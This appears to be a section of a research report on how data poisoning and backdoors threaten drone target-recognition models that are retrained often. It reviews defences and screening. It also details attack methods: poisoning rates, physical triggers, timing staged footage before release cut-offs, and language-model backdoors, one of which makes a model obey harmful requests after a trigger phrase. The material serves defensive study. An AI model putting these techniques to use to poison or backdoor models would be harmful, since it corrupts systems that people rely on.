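Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) study a more general version of this problem in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. They add up the costs of a model's errors and of each retraining over a fixed number of periods, and prove that the best schedule contains at most H − √(α/L) retrainings. H is the number of periods, L is the largest difference in error rate between one version and the next on the same data, and α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. With 26 two-week periods, L = 0.02 and α = 0.5, the limit is 21, though the best number could be much lower. They mention that deploying a new model generally carries more risk, but they do not model an attacker.

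The harm from staleness also depends on where people use the model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures it by the queries a model receives, so errors on inputs nobody queries count for little. Similarly, a model that can't recognise striped trucks loses little in a sector where none drive. An army could send a new version to the sectors where vehicles have new paint and keep the older one elsewhere, which would also limit how many drones a contaminated release reaches.

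### When a contaminated model labels the next batch

Model-assisted labelling can turn one successful attack into a self-sustaining fault. Suppose a contaminated model classifies 40% of marked tanks as decoys. The enemy starts to mark its real tanks, and the next batch of footage contains 500 frames of them. The model suggests the label "decoy" for 200 of these frames. If annotators correct half of those labels, the defender adds 100 falsely labelled frames of real tanks to its own training data, even if the attack began with correctly labelled plywood decoys.

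*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines an extreme case, in which a model's predictions on unlabelled images become the training labels for those images without a human check. An attacker who can influence those predictions doesn't need access to any label file.

Whether the fault grows depends on how many wrong proposals the annotators miss and how strongly wrong labels affect the next model. Suppose each percentage point of wrong labels on marked tanks produces 1.5 points of error in the next model. If annotators miss half of the wrong proposals, the error is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 in each cycle, and falls from 40% to 30%, then 23%. If they miss 80%, the multiplier is 1.2 and the error rises to 48%, then 58%. A short cycle speeds up either process, so the fault can clear in weeks instead of years if checking is good,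 but can become entrenched before anyone has collected much evidence of it if checking is poor.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a limit on how much bias can build up in a similar process, where people label m new examples in each round and the current model labels k. If a single round of training adds at most δ to some bias in the model's predictions, the total added bias never exceeds (m + k)/m × δ, however many rounds there are. If people label 5,000 frames in a batch of 20,000, the limit is 4δ. If they label only 1,000, it is 20δ. Retraining more often does not raise the limit as long as people keep labelling the same share.

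Two assumptions in this analysis fail in a war. The first is that images come from the same source in every round, but an enemy changes its equipment. The second is that human labels are independent of the model, but model-assisted labelling can sway annotators. A frame would count fully towards m only if the person labelling it had not seen the model's proposed label. δ may also be large for a backdoor, because the trigger is meant to produce behaviour that is rare in the ordinary data.

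### Attackers who take account of the order of the data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker corrupts one fixed dataset. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies models that learn from a stream of examples, where an early example influences every later update. The attacker in the paper knows the whole stream in advance, as well as the training method and any defences, and can change a limited number of examples.

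The experiments tested this attacker on simple two-class problems, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, with streams of 400 examples. Attacks that took account of the order of the examples generally did more damage than attacks that ignored it or only flipped labels. When only the final model counted, and the size of each update stayed constant or shrank slowly, the best examples to corrupt were near the end of the stream. When updates shrank quickly, the best examples to corrupt were near the beginning, because the model had largely stopped learning after that.

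A drone model that developers release and then freeze resembles the case in which only the final model counts. If training weights recent footage heavily, an enemy would therefore do best to stage scenes shortly before the cut-off for a release. The enemy would have to guess the cut-off date, which is easier when releases follow a regular schedule.

No army knows every frame its enemy will collect. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that an attacker knows the future training data. The attacker sees only the data that has arrived so far and can change only the current example, yet the attacks were still near-optimal in experiments. However, this attacker can edit the example directly, which gives it more control than a soldier has over a passing drone's footage.

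*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates the worst that an attacker can do if it watches every update and adapts. The simplest case is a program that estimates an average by the rule: new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new data point, where η is the weight on new data. A data point has a weight of η at first and η(1 − η)ᵐ after m further updates. With η = 0.5, its influence starts at 50% and falls to about 3% after four more updates. With η = 0.1, it starts at 10% and is still 6.6% after four more. Lowering the weight on new data therefore reduces a poisoned data point's immediate effect but makes that effect fade more slowly.

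Bose and colleagues derived guarantees only for averages and linear classifiers, and they leave deep networks to future work. Their work therefore explains the trade-off but gives drone developers no usable guarantee.

### A guarantee based on voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker made no more than a stated number of changes to the training data. The best-known example for image classifiers comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It works in three steps:

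- A fixed rule based only on each image's own content assigns it to one of k groups.
- Developers train a separate model on each group.
- All k models vote on every new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training image changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose that 34 of 50 models vote "tank", 14 vote "truck" and 2 vote "decoy". Each poisoned image can move at most one vote from "tank" to "truck", which narrows the 20-vote gap by 2. The result is safe against any 9 added or removed images, and against 10 if the rule for ties favours "tank". Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The proof requires that training on the same group always produces the same model.

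The guarantee is much weaker for harder tasks. With 60,000 handwritten digits in 1,200 groups, at least half of the test images were safe against 448 changes, and the combined model was 96% accurate. With about 39,000 images of traffic signs in 50 groups, at least half were safe against 20 changes, and accuracy was 89%. Doubling the number of groups to 100 cut accuracy to 56%, because each model had too few images to learn from, and reduced the 20 changes to 4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the best setting kept at least half of the test images safe against 9 changes, with 70% accuracy.

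None of the results on photographs comes close to covering 400 staged frames. Video makes the problem worse, because a rule that assigns frames to groups by their pixels would scatter one staged scene across all 50 groups. Developers could instead assign each whole flight to one group, so that it influences only one vote however many frames it contains. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to data whose parts depend on one another, provided that changing any one object can affect only one group. A flight could be treated as one object if a reliable record links each frame to its flight. But if 12 crews film the same decoys, the scene can still reach 12 groups.

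The method also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. If a new stripe makes clean models mistake tanks for trucks, the vote will be wrong without any poisoning.

Later work has increased the guarantees more than the range of attacks they cover. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each example in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that one false label is always enough to change a model's vote. On CIFAR-10, its method with 10 groups tolerated up to 26.5% more false labels than the older method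 with 1,000. Training 10 models is much more practical than training 1,000, but the proof covers only false labels, so it would not apply to a staged scene that annotators labelled correctly. The main results are also for idealised, infinitely wide networks.

Much better defences may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples for a task, no defence using N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Suppose a model needs ten pictures of a vehicle to recognise it. If the vehicle appears in one frame in 100, n is about 1,000, and a defence using about a million frames could tolerate at most roughly 1,000 poisoned ones. If it appears in one frame in 10,000, n is about 100,000 and the limit falls to roughly 10. New paint schemes are by definition rare in the data, so recognition of the targets that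 make fast retraining necessary would also be the hardest to protect from poisoning.

### A guarantee based on dates

Wang and Feizi group data by date instead. They describe an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (the time between its first and last poisoned examples). The attacker can add or remove any number of examples during that time but cannot directly set their dates.

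In their method, developers train one model on each period's data, and the latest k models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models vote and the attack began no more than three months ago, so it can have affected only the newest three. If 15 of the 21 older models vote "tank" and 6 vote "truck", "tank" still wins by 15 to 9 even if the newest three all vote "truck". The proof holds no matter how many frames the enemy staged.

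The researchers tested this on about 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, with simulated monthly updates. With 24 models voting, a sizeable share of the test headlines was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The task had 41 categories, and accuracy fell only slightly from a modest 54%.

This defence needs frequent updates. In 48 weeks, a 14-day cycle produces 24 models, while a 180-day cycle produces one or two, too few for a useful vote. Training takes little extra computation, because developers add one model per cycle and keep the old ones. Running 24 models on a drone is harder. Wang and Feizi reduce the computation by sharing most of the network and training only the last layer separately for each period, but the defence then depends on the shared part being trustworthy.

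A larger problem is that the vote delays the system's response to genuine changes as well as staged ones. If Russia introduces a new stripe and all the older models mistake striped trucks for something else, 13 of the 24 models must learn the stripe before the vote classifies those trucks correctly. At one new model every 14 days, that takes 26 weeks, as long as the slow cycle that fast retraining was supposed to replace. A vote among fewer models would adapt sooner but tolerate only shorter attacks. A developer could let a new model overrule the vote on frames with independent confirmation, but the proof would not cover those exceptions.

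The assumption about dates is reasonable for video from an army's own drones. For a clip from Telegram, developers should use the day they collected it, since the person who posted it may have lied about when it was filmed. The guarantee fails if an insider changes the date field or an enemy stages scenes for longer than the guarantee covers. Adapting within the time limit should not help an attacker, because the proof only counts how many models an attack can reach in that time, although Bose and colleagues describe Wang and Feizi's attacker as one that plans all its poisoning in advance.

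Neither guarantee applies directly to target recognition models, because both are for classifiers, which give one output per input. Two object detectors may draw their boxes in slightly different places, or only one may detect an object. Developers would need a rule for deciding which boxes count as votes for the same object, and would have to prove that an attacker could not exploit it through a poisoned model. They could instead give each model a narrower task, such as classifying whether a given square of the image contains a tank, and count the votes. That would protect the result for each square but not the exact position of the box that guides a drone.

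As of early December 2026, searches had found no published guarantee against poisoning for object detectors. Liezenga and colleagues cite one provable defence for detectors, DetectorGuard, but it protects an already trained model against evasion by patches that hide objects. Their own method, AutoDetect, screens images for signs of poisoning, without a provable guarantee.

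## Experiments that poisoned image recognition models

Developers have no proof to rely on, so they have to judge the danger to object detectors from experiments. The experiment closest to drone targeting is by Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, who poisoned models that recognise military vehicles. Most other teams attacked classifiers, or detectors of everyday objects, traffic signs or people.

### TNO's attack on a military vehicle detector

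Large public collections of military images are scarce, so the TNO team built its own, MilCivVeh, from online sources. Its 1,456 images contain 2,438 labelled vehicles in three classes. Most of the images are ground-level views, and the vehicles look larger than they would in most drone footage.

The team used a modified version of BadDet, an attack from 2022. They blended a small coloured square into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then fine-tuned the two YOLO models and tested each on clean images and on images with the square. They repeated this with squares from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The table gives the most successful run at each poisoning rate.

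| Model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical in this form. It seldom worked at a 20% poisoning rate. At 40%, F1 in the best runs fell by 23 to 26 points, which a developer would notice when testing the model on correctly labelled images. Anyone who looked through the training data would also soon find tanks labelled as trucks.

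The size of the square had no consistent effect either. With YOLOv10 at 30%, the smallest square succeeded 39.4% of the time and no other size exceeded 24%. An attacker would have to find a good setting by trial and error, which is difficult without the defender's model or a close copy.

The false labels also make the success rates hard to interpret, because in many cases the models misclassified clean images as trucks about as often as images with the square, or more often. The team added the 20% runs to investigate this, but the attack worked too rarely in those runs to give an answer. A model trained on the same false labels, with no squares in the images, would be a better control. Without one, 52.2% is only an upper bound on the square's effect, which may be close to zero.

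The experiment is better evidence about bad labels than about backdoors. With 30% of the training images falsely labelled, F1 on clean images fell from about 94% to between 77% and 86%. A front full of decoys could produce a similar share of wrong "tank" labels without anyone poisoning the data. TNO could measure the damage because its test labels were correct. An army might miss it if its test set contained the same decoys with the same wrong labels.

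### BadDet's original results and a stricter retest

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) had more success with the original attack. They poisoned 30% of the training images in two standard collections of everyday photographs and tried to make YOLOv3 classify every object as a person. The attack succeeded for 48.5% of objects in MS COCO and 75.7% in VOC2007, compared with TNO's best result of 28.9% for the same model and poisoning rate. For a related attack that changes one object at a time, they attribute the lower success on MS COCO to its many small objects, which the model fails to detect even with the trigger. Vehicles filmed from high altitude are also small, so the VOC2007 figure is probably a poor guide to drone footage.

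The attack's success rate depended heavily on the attacker's aim. When Chan and colleagues taught the models to draw a false "person" box around a pattern only 9 pixels wide, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate. A model only has to recognise the pattern to draw a false box, whereas changing an object's class requires the pattern to outweigh everything else the model has learned about the object. But false boxes may be the least useful to an army, since plywood decoys already attract munitions.

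Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, retested several attacks and found that the usual success rate can be misleading, because a detector can draw two boxes round the same object, one with the attacker's class and one with the correct class. On MS COCO, the original one-object attack produced the attacker's class about 99% of the time with three different detectors, but those detectors still found the correct class for 45% to 76% of the objects. A drone whose model labels a tank as both "truck" and "tank" might still attack it. When the team poisoned every eligible training image, two of the four detector types still drew double boxes.

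The researchers concluded that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector. Their results for YOLOv5 on traffic signs are an exception, which matters because drone developers often use YOLO models. The original attack made YOLOv5 assign the wrong class to 93% to 97% of signs with a blue square, and the model found the correct class for 3% to 8%. In tests on photographs of real signs with physical squares, the attack succeeded for 81% to 82%, and the model found the correct class for 18% to 22%. The attack still depended on false labels and a high poisoning rate.

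Hiding an object completely was harder. In tests on the physical signs, older hiding attacks succeeded against YOLOv5 between 20% and 51% of the time. Dunnett and colleagues raised the success rate to between 66% and 69% with their own method, which adds a penalty during training whenever the model confidently recognises an object with the trigger. This requires control of the training program, so a compromised engineer or supplier might be able to use the method, but soldiers staging a scene could not.

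### Low poisoning rates, correct labels and physical triggers

Other attacks on detectors have worked with much less poisoned data. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a trigger pattern that could pass for decoration on clothing. The attack success rate was 57.5% with 1% of the data poisoned, 78.3% with 2% and 85.0% with 5%. Poisoning 50% of the data added only another five percentage points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, unlike in TNO's experiment. The researchers also put the pattern on a T-shirt and filmed it in a corridor and on a rooftop, where folds and changing light could distort it.

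Some triggers are ordinary features of a scene rather than special patterns. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an earlier attack triggered by the angle at which an object was turned, though only a few kinds of object can be turned that way in real scenes. Another attack used combinations of objects in the same image. An army could try using a tank parked beside a certain kind of trailer as the trigger, and an annotator looking for odd markings would have no reason to question it.

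*DETOUR* (2026) describes a printable trigger that works across different positions, sizes and viewing angles. The attackers trained the model on many versions of the trigger, whereas TNO's main attack put one square in the same corner every time. TNO's erratic results may therefore be partly due to a crude attack. But DETOUR exploits the way the DETR family of detectors spreads information across an image, so it may not work as well on YOLO.

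Correct labels make the attacker's task harder, but not impossible. Dunnett and colleagues retested Align, a 2023 method that places the trigger in the background of training images. The correct label has no box there, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. It may then fail to detect an object that carries the trigger. On MS COCO, this hid 32% to 38% of objects. Triggers of varying sizes hid 55% to 80%, but the detector that missed 80% also lost about 12 points of mAP on clean images.

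Align is probably the published method closest to what an army could do by staging scenes, because honest annotators would not draw a box round a patterned sheet on empty ground. But the researchers added their triggers digitally and could place them exactly where they wanted. An army would depend on drones filming the sheets, someone selecting those frames for training, and the pattern looking similar on a moving vehicle.

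T-shirts have been the most common physical trigger. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), an ordinary T-shirt hid its wearer from a detector. How well the trigger worked depended partly on the settings in which the researchers collected the poisoned images, and adding a few images for uncommon settings helped where it had failed. If an enemy staged all its scenes in one sunny field, its trigger might similarly fail in fog or snow. *TransCAB* (2022) combined a T-shirt trigger with correct annotations and tested it on real video. But it assumes that the developer gets training data from outsiders, so the attacker can prepare the image files. A soldier in front of an enemy drone cannot prepare the files that the drone records.

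The lowest poisoning rates come from attacks on classifiers. In *Checkerboard* (2026), the attackers changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels and left the labels correct. They poisoned 20 images in CIFAR-10, or 0.04% of the data, and the attack succeeded up to 95.7% of the time. On a dataset of larger photographs in 100 classes, they poisoned 520 images, or 0.4%, and it succeeded more than 83% of the time. Earlier attacks of this type often required attackers to train their own model to design the trigger, but Checkerboard uses a fixed formula. Liezenga and colleagues had warned that such attacks would pose a much greater risk than BadDet if someone adapted them to detectors. But changes this small could disappear in the blur and compression of drone video, so the attacker would probably need access to the stored files.

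Uneven data can also help an attacker. *RPP* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 95% after poisoning 0.3% of a dataset in which some classes had far fewer examples than others. Combat footage is likely to be uneven too, with many trucks and few air-defence launchers. The paper also found that attacks were less effective when the trigger had to be very faint, so success at a low poisoning rate doesn't mean an attack will work when other conditions are also difficult.

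These experiments contradict part of TNO's caution. An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor in a detector by poisoning less than a fifth of the training data, without an obvious drop in accuracy, and a physical object can activate it. Defence planners should assume that poisoning about 1% of the data could be enough for an intruder, an insider or a data supplier. That would be 50 frames in a set of 5,000, or 50,000 in Ukraine's central dataset of 5 million.

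TNO's doubts still apply to an enemy that can only arrange what the cameras film. As of early December 2026, searches had found no experiment in which one team staged scenes, another filmed them from the air and labelled them honestly, and a detector trained on that footage failed on real vehicles.

### Does later clean training remove the effect?

A developer who starts from a poisoned pre-trained model will usually fine-tune it on clean footage of their own. Chan and colleagues tested this by poisoning models on MS COCO and then fine-tuning them on clean VOC images.

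| Effect of the trigger on YOLOv3 | Poisoning rate | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a false "person" | 10% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Hides a person | 20% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Changes one object to "person" | 30% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Changes every object to "person" | 30% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

Fine-tuning mostly removed the attacks that change an object's class, including the one TNO used, but had little effect on the attacks that add or hide objects. The effect also varied by class. After fine-tuning, the one-object trigger still changed 38% of cars to "person" but only 5% of televisions. Chan and colleagues explain that the two collections define "television" differently, so the model had to relearn that class. A model that an army fine-tunes on similar footage of the same tanks would have less to relearn, so more of the backdoor might survive.

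Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40% of signs. A brief update with a few hundred frames of new camouflage is therefore unlikely to remove a backdoor from a poisoned model.

Repeated updates may be better at removing backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* trained a classifier on a sequence of five tasks, each with two new classes of small photographs. The researchers planted three common types of backdoor during the first task, and all of them failed after two or three more tasks. The trigger was no longer the part of the image that most influenced the result, and real features, such as a dog's face, took its place. If one retraining cycle had the same effect as one of these tasks, a backdoor would last four to six weeks in a model retrained every 14 days.

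The effect of the poisoning would probably last longer in a drone model than it did in the experiment. Each task in the experiment introduced new classes, which changes the weights more than another month of footage of the same vehicles would. Armies also have good reason to keep training on their archived footage, including any poisoned frames, so that the model still recognizes older equipment.

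Attackers with more access made their backdoors last. In one version, they altered the code that calculates the model's errors during training. In another, they controlled the training of a single task and hid the trigger in the weights that later training would change least. All later tasks used clean data and unaltered code, yet this second attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time, and never less than 82%, across six continual-learning methods. A supplier of pre-trained models would have this control, so frequent updates offer little protection against a skilled supplier who plants a backdoor.

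Developers can't tell how long a backdoor will last from how well it works at first. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor in a language model using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean text. The backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100% with each mixture, but faded at different speeds during at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. A developer who finds a backdoor therefore can't assume that a set number of clean updates will remove it.

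### When the model selects or labels its own training images

Fast updates encourage developers to use the current model to help prepare new training data. One method is active learning, in which the model selects images for people to label, often those it classifies with the least confidence. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies clean-label backdoors in this setting, where the attacker cannot change any labels and must use images that look normal to the annotators.

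Selecting which frames to label can greatly increase the poisoning rate. Suppose 50 of 100,000 candidate frames are staged, a rate of 0.05%. If the model selects 2,000 frames for labelling and all 50 are among them, the rate rises to 2.5%. Frames with a new marking are likely to be selected because the marking was not in the model's training data. It is unclear whether Ukrainian developers select frames this way, but any method that favours unfamiliar vehicles would have a similar effect. A method that ignored those vehicles would defeat the purpose of retraining.

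The risk is greater when a model labels some of its own training data. Nicholas Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) examined classifiers that learn from a small labelled set and from their own predicted labels for a large unlabelled one. An attacker who poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled images could make the model misclassify chosen images. Comparable clean-label attacks on ordinary training needed to poison 1% of the labelled data.

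Unlabelled images are also easier to poison because no one has to accept a label for them. A developer might collect them from social media with little checking, assuming that images without labels can do little harm. Carlini also found that existing poisoning defences were poorly suited to training that uses unlabelled images.

Model-assisted labelling falls between the two cases that Carlini compared. If annotators examine every proposed label, the attacker has to get past them, as in ordinary training. If they accept proposals without looking, the model is in effect learning from its own guesses. A team that checks only low-confidence proposals would leave the model's confident errors in the training set, and those are the errors an attacker would want to produce.

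### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Most experiments on images report the percentage of training images poisoned, which can hide the effect of the number poisoned. The TNO team poisoned fewer than 300 images at a rate of 20%, while Chan and colleagues poisoned tens of thousands by altering 30% of MS COCO's training images. TNO's attack may have been weak partly because it used too few poisoned images, in which case the same attack might work at a much lower rate in a larger dataset.

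The number of poisoned images can't fully explain how well the attack works, because the original attack worked better on VOC2007, which has fewer than 10,000 images, than on the much larger MS COCO. Each of these experiments also varied the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to keep the poisoned images the same and change the amount of clean data.

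Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps. The researchers suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps for the attack to work.

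The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely between tasks. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to plant a backdoor in a language model that operates software tools. They made 161 training runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data and counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, and other attacks may need several times as many.

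Clarke and colleagues found that more clean data can also help the attacker. In one experiment, they instructed a copy of a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned the original model on these lists, and it still answered Michael in English. After they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

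They propose a simple formula for the strength of the effect:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

L is the share of the unwanted behaviour that appears with the trigger, P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration.

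With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L is only about 6% even with the 100,000 matching clean examples. In this formula, the number of poisoned examples limits how high L can go, and closely matching clean data raises L towards that limit. The formula is a simplified hypothesis and cannot predict how a detector would behave.

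Their experiment with handwritten digits is closer to drone vision, though still far from it. The model almost always classified patched test images of 0 to 4, the digits they had poisoned, as 7, with or without extra clean data. Adding clean pictures of 0 to 4 affected the patch's success rate only on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers had never poisoned. Adding more clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced the success rate on those digits from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the result depended on which clean images they added.

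This suggests that clean data might spread a trigger from one class to another in a drone model. If the poisoned frames showed only trucks with a certain marking, an archive full of plain trucks might teach the model to react to the marking wherever it appeared, including on artillery. A developer who suspects a marking should test it on every important class, not just the one in the suspicious frames. This inference rests on an experiment that used a very small network and false labels.

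The language-model results suggest that a large archive may not protect a drone's target recognition model from a fixed number of poisoned frames, so developers should record the number of suspicious frames they find as well as the percentage. A given attack probably also fails below some minimum number of poisoned frames, but nobody has measured that minimum for this kind of model.

The figure of 250 from language models does not apply directly to drone detectors. A trigger phrase contains the same characters every time, while a painted stripe looks different depending on distance, light, mud and camera angle. An attacker who poisons a language model usually writes both the trigger and the desired response, which is like controlling both an image and its label, but soldiers who stage a scene control neither the image file nor the label. Souly and colleagues found no sign that the number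 of poisoned examples needed depended on model size within the range they tested, but the smallest model they trained from scratch had 600 million weights, many times more than a typical detector on a drone. Whether their finding holds for much smaller detectors is unknown.

Researchers could answer this without secret data. They could paint a marking on a few vehicles, film them from a drone on several days and have independent annotators label the footage. They could then add the same 50, 250 or 1,000 frames to archives of different sizes and fine-tune a YOLO model on each. Testing the models on marked and unmarked vehicles from other flights would show whether the archive's size mattered. Counting flights as well as frames would show whether 250 views of one truck have as much effect as 250 different trucks.

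## Experiments on finding poisoned images before training

If a few hundred frames can plant a backdoor, the obvious defence is to find them before they enter the training set. Most published screening methods are for models that classify everyday photographs. The closest to drone targeting is AutoDetect, which the TNO team built alongside its poisoned military vehicle detector.

### How AutoDetect works

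AutoDetect looks for small areas that are unlike anything in ordinary photographs, such as a pasted-on square. It uses only the images, so it can run before anyone has trained a detector. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and then rebuilds the image from that code. It rebuilds patterns well if they were common in its training images, and badly if they were rare. Liezenga and colleagues trained it on MS COCO's everyday photographs, then screened images in four steps:

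1. The autoencoder rebuilds the image, and the program measures how far each rebuilt pixel is from the original.
2. A window of 25 by 25 pixels slides across the 320-by-320 image one pixel at a time, and the program averages the error inside it at each position.
3. The program does the same for a small set of clean images and fits a bell curve to all their window averages. For the military vehicles, this set held 99 images, few enough to check by hand.
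4. The program takes the new image's largest window average and flags the image if that value lies above a chosen percentile of the curve. The team suggests the 95th or higher.

Using the largest average matters because the square covers only 0.6% of the image and would hardly change the overall error. The 95th percentile comes from a curve that describes windows, and each image contains more than 87,000 of them, so it doesn't mean that AutoDetect flags 5% of clean images. Developers would have to measure the false alarm rate on their own clean images.

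### Results, time and memory

The team compared methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of poisoned images that a screen catches against the share of clean images it wrongly flags, as the threshold loosens. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

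| Image set | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |
| Military vehicles | 0.941 | – | 0.902 | 0.538 |

PAD looks for areas of an image that don't match their surroundings, and needs no clean images for comparison. PaDIM, a method from factory inspection, compares each part of an image with the same part of normal images, which works when every picture shows the same product in the same position. TRACE, from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), inspects the output of an already trained detector. It changes the background and flags images whose detections stay unusually consistent, since a trigger tends to work against any background. Its scores in the table come from its developers' tests with YOLO.

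Some of the methods tested against AutoDetect would be hard to fit into a short retraining cycle. PatchCore, another factory method, used more than 100 GB of memory, so the team gave it only 5% of the training images in the two larger collections, and it did no better than guessing on MS COCO. PaDIM could use only 10% of MS COCO's training images. PAD would have taken more than a week to process the full test sets, so the team tested it on 10% of the MS COCO test images and 25% of those in VOC2007. AutoDetect could easily finish the full sets within a week on similar hardware.

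### Why a plywood tank would pass

The test favoured AutoDetect in several ways. Every test image appeared twice, once clean and once with a square, so half were poisoned. The squares were digital, and most of the experiments used squares the same size as the window. When the team shrank the square to 15 pixels but kept the 25-pixel window, AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.527. At 10 pixels, it fell to 0.503. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small squares can do much damage, although 10 pixels was the most successful size in one of their experiments.

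The military images were few and mostly taken from the ground. The team also didn't remove the flagged images and retrain a detector, so it is unclear how much protection the screen would give.

A realistic decoy poses a more basic problem. An unedited photo of a plywood tank in a field contains the same kinds of shapes and textures as a photo of a real one, so no part of it is especially hard to reconstruct. If the annotator labels the decoy "tank", the error is in the label, which AutoDetect doesn't use. A picture of a real tank likewise gets the same score whether its label is "tank" or "truck". Liezenga and colleagues themselves expect AutoDetect to do poorly against poisoning that doesn't use patches.

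AutoDetect might flag a decoy with a bold marking, because it was best at finding a high-contrast chessboard pattern. But it would probably also flag a genuine truck with zebra stripes for the same reason, and developers need pictures of that truck for training.

### How much work a screen creates

When poisoning is rare, a screen with a high AUROC can still flag mostly clean images. If 400 frames in a batch of 20,000 are poisoned, a screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would send reviewers 360 poisoned frames and 980 clean ones.

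- Poisoned frames flagged: 90% of 400 = 360
- Clean frames flagged: 5% of 19,600 = 980
- Total for review: 1,340, of which 27% are poisoned
- Time at 30 seconds each: about 11 hours

Two people could review the flagged frames from one batch in a day, though the 40 poisoned frames that the screen missed would still go into training. If half the batch were poisoned, as in TNO's test, 95% of the flagged frames would be poisoned. The same screen would wrongly flag about 250,000 frames in an archive of 5 million. Reviewing those would take more than 2,000 hours, or about ten weeks for five people. Screening each batch as it arrives is therefore much more practical than searching the archive later.

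In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 5% of 50,000 small photographs, mostly by changing labels at random. Their screen for corrupted images had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 98% of them, but only a third of the images it flagged were corrupted. Other settings of the screen wrongly flagged up to 33% of the clean images.

Thirty seconds is reasonable for a simple visual check. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues asked 11 people whether each box in a set of street scenes contained a pedestrian. All 11 answers together took 38 seconds per box, compared with 44 seconds for one person to draw a box. But this simple check introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers concluded that poor-quality corrections can add more errors than they remove. Finding a thermal image or a later strike video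 would take longer. At five minutes a frame, checking the 1,340 flagged frames would take 112 hours.

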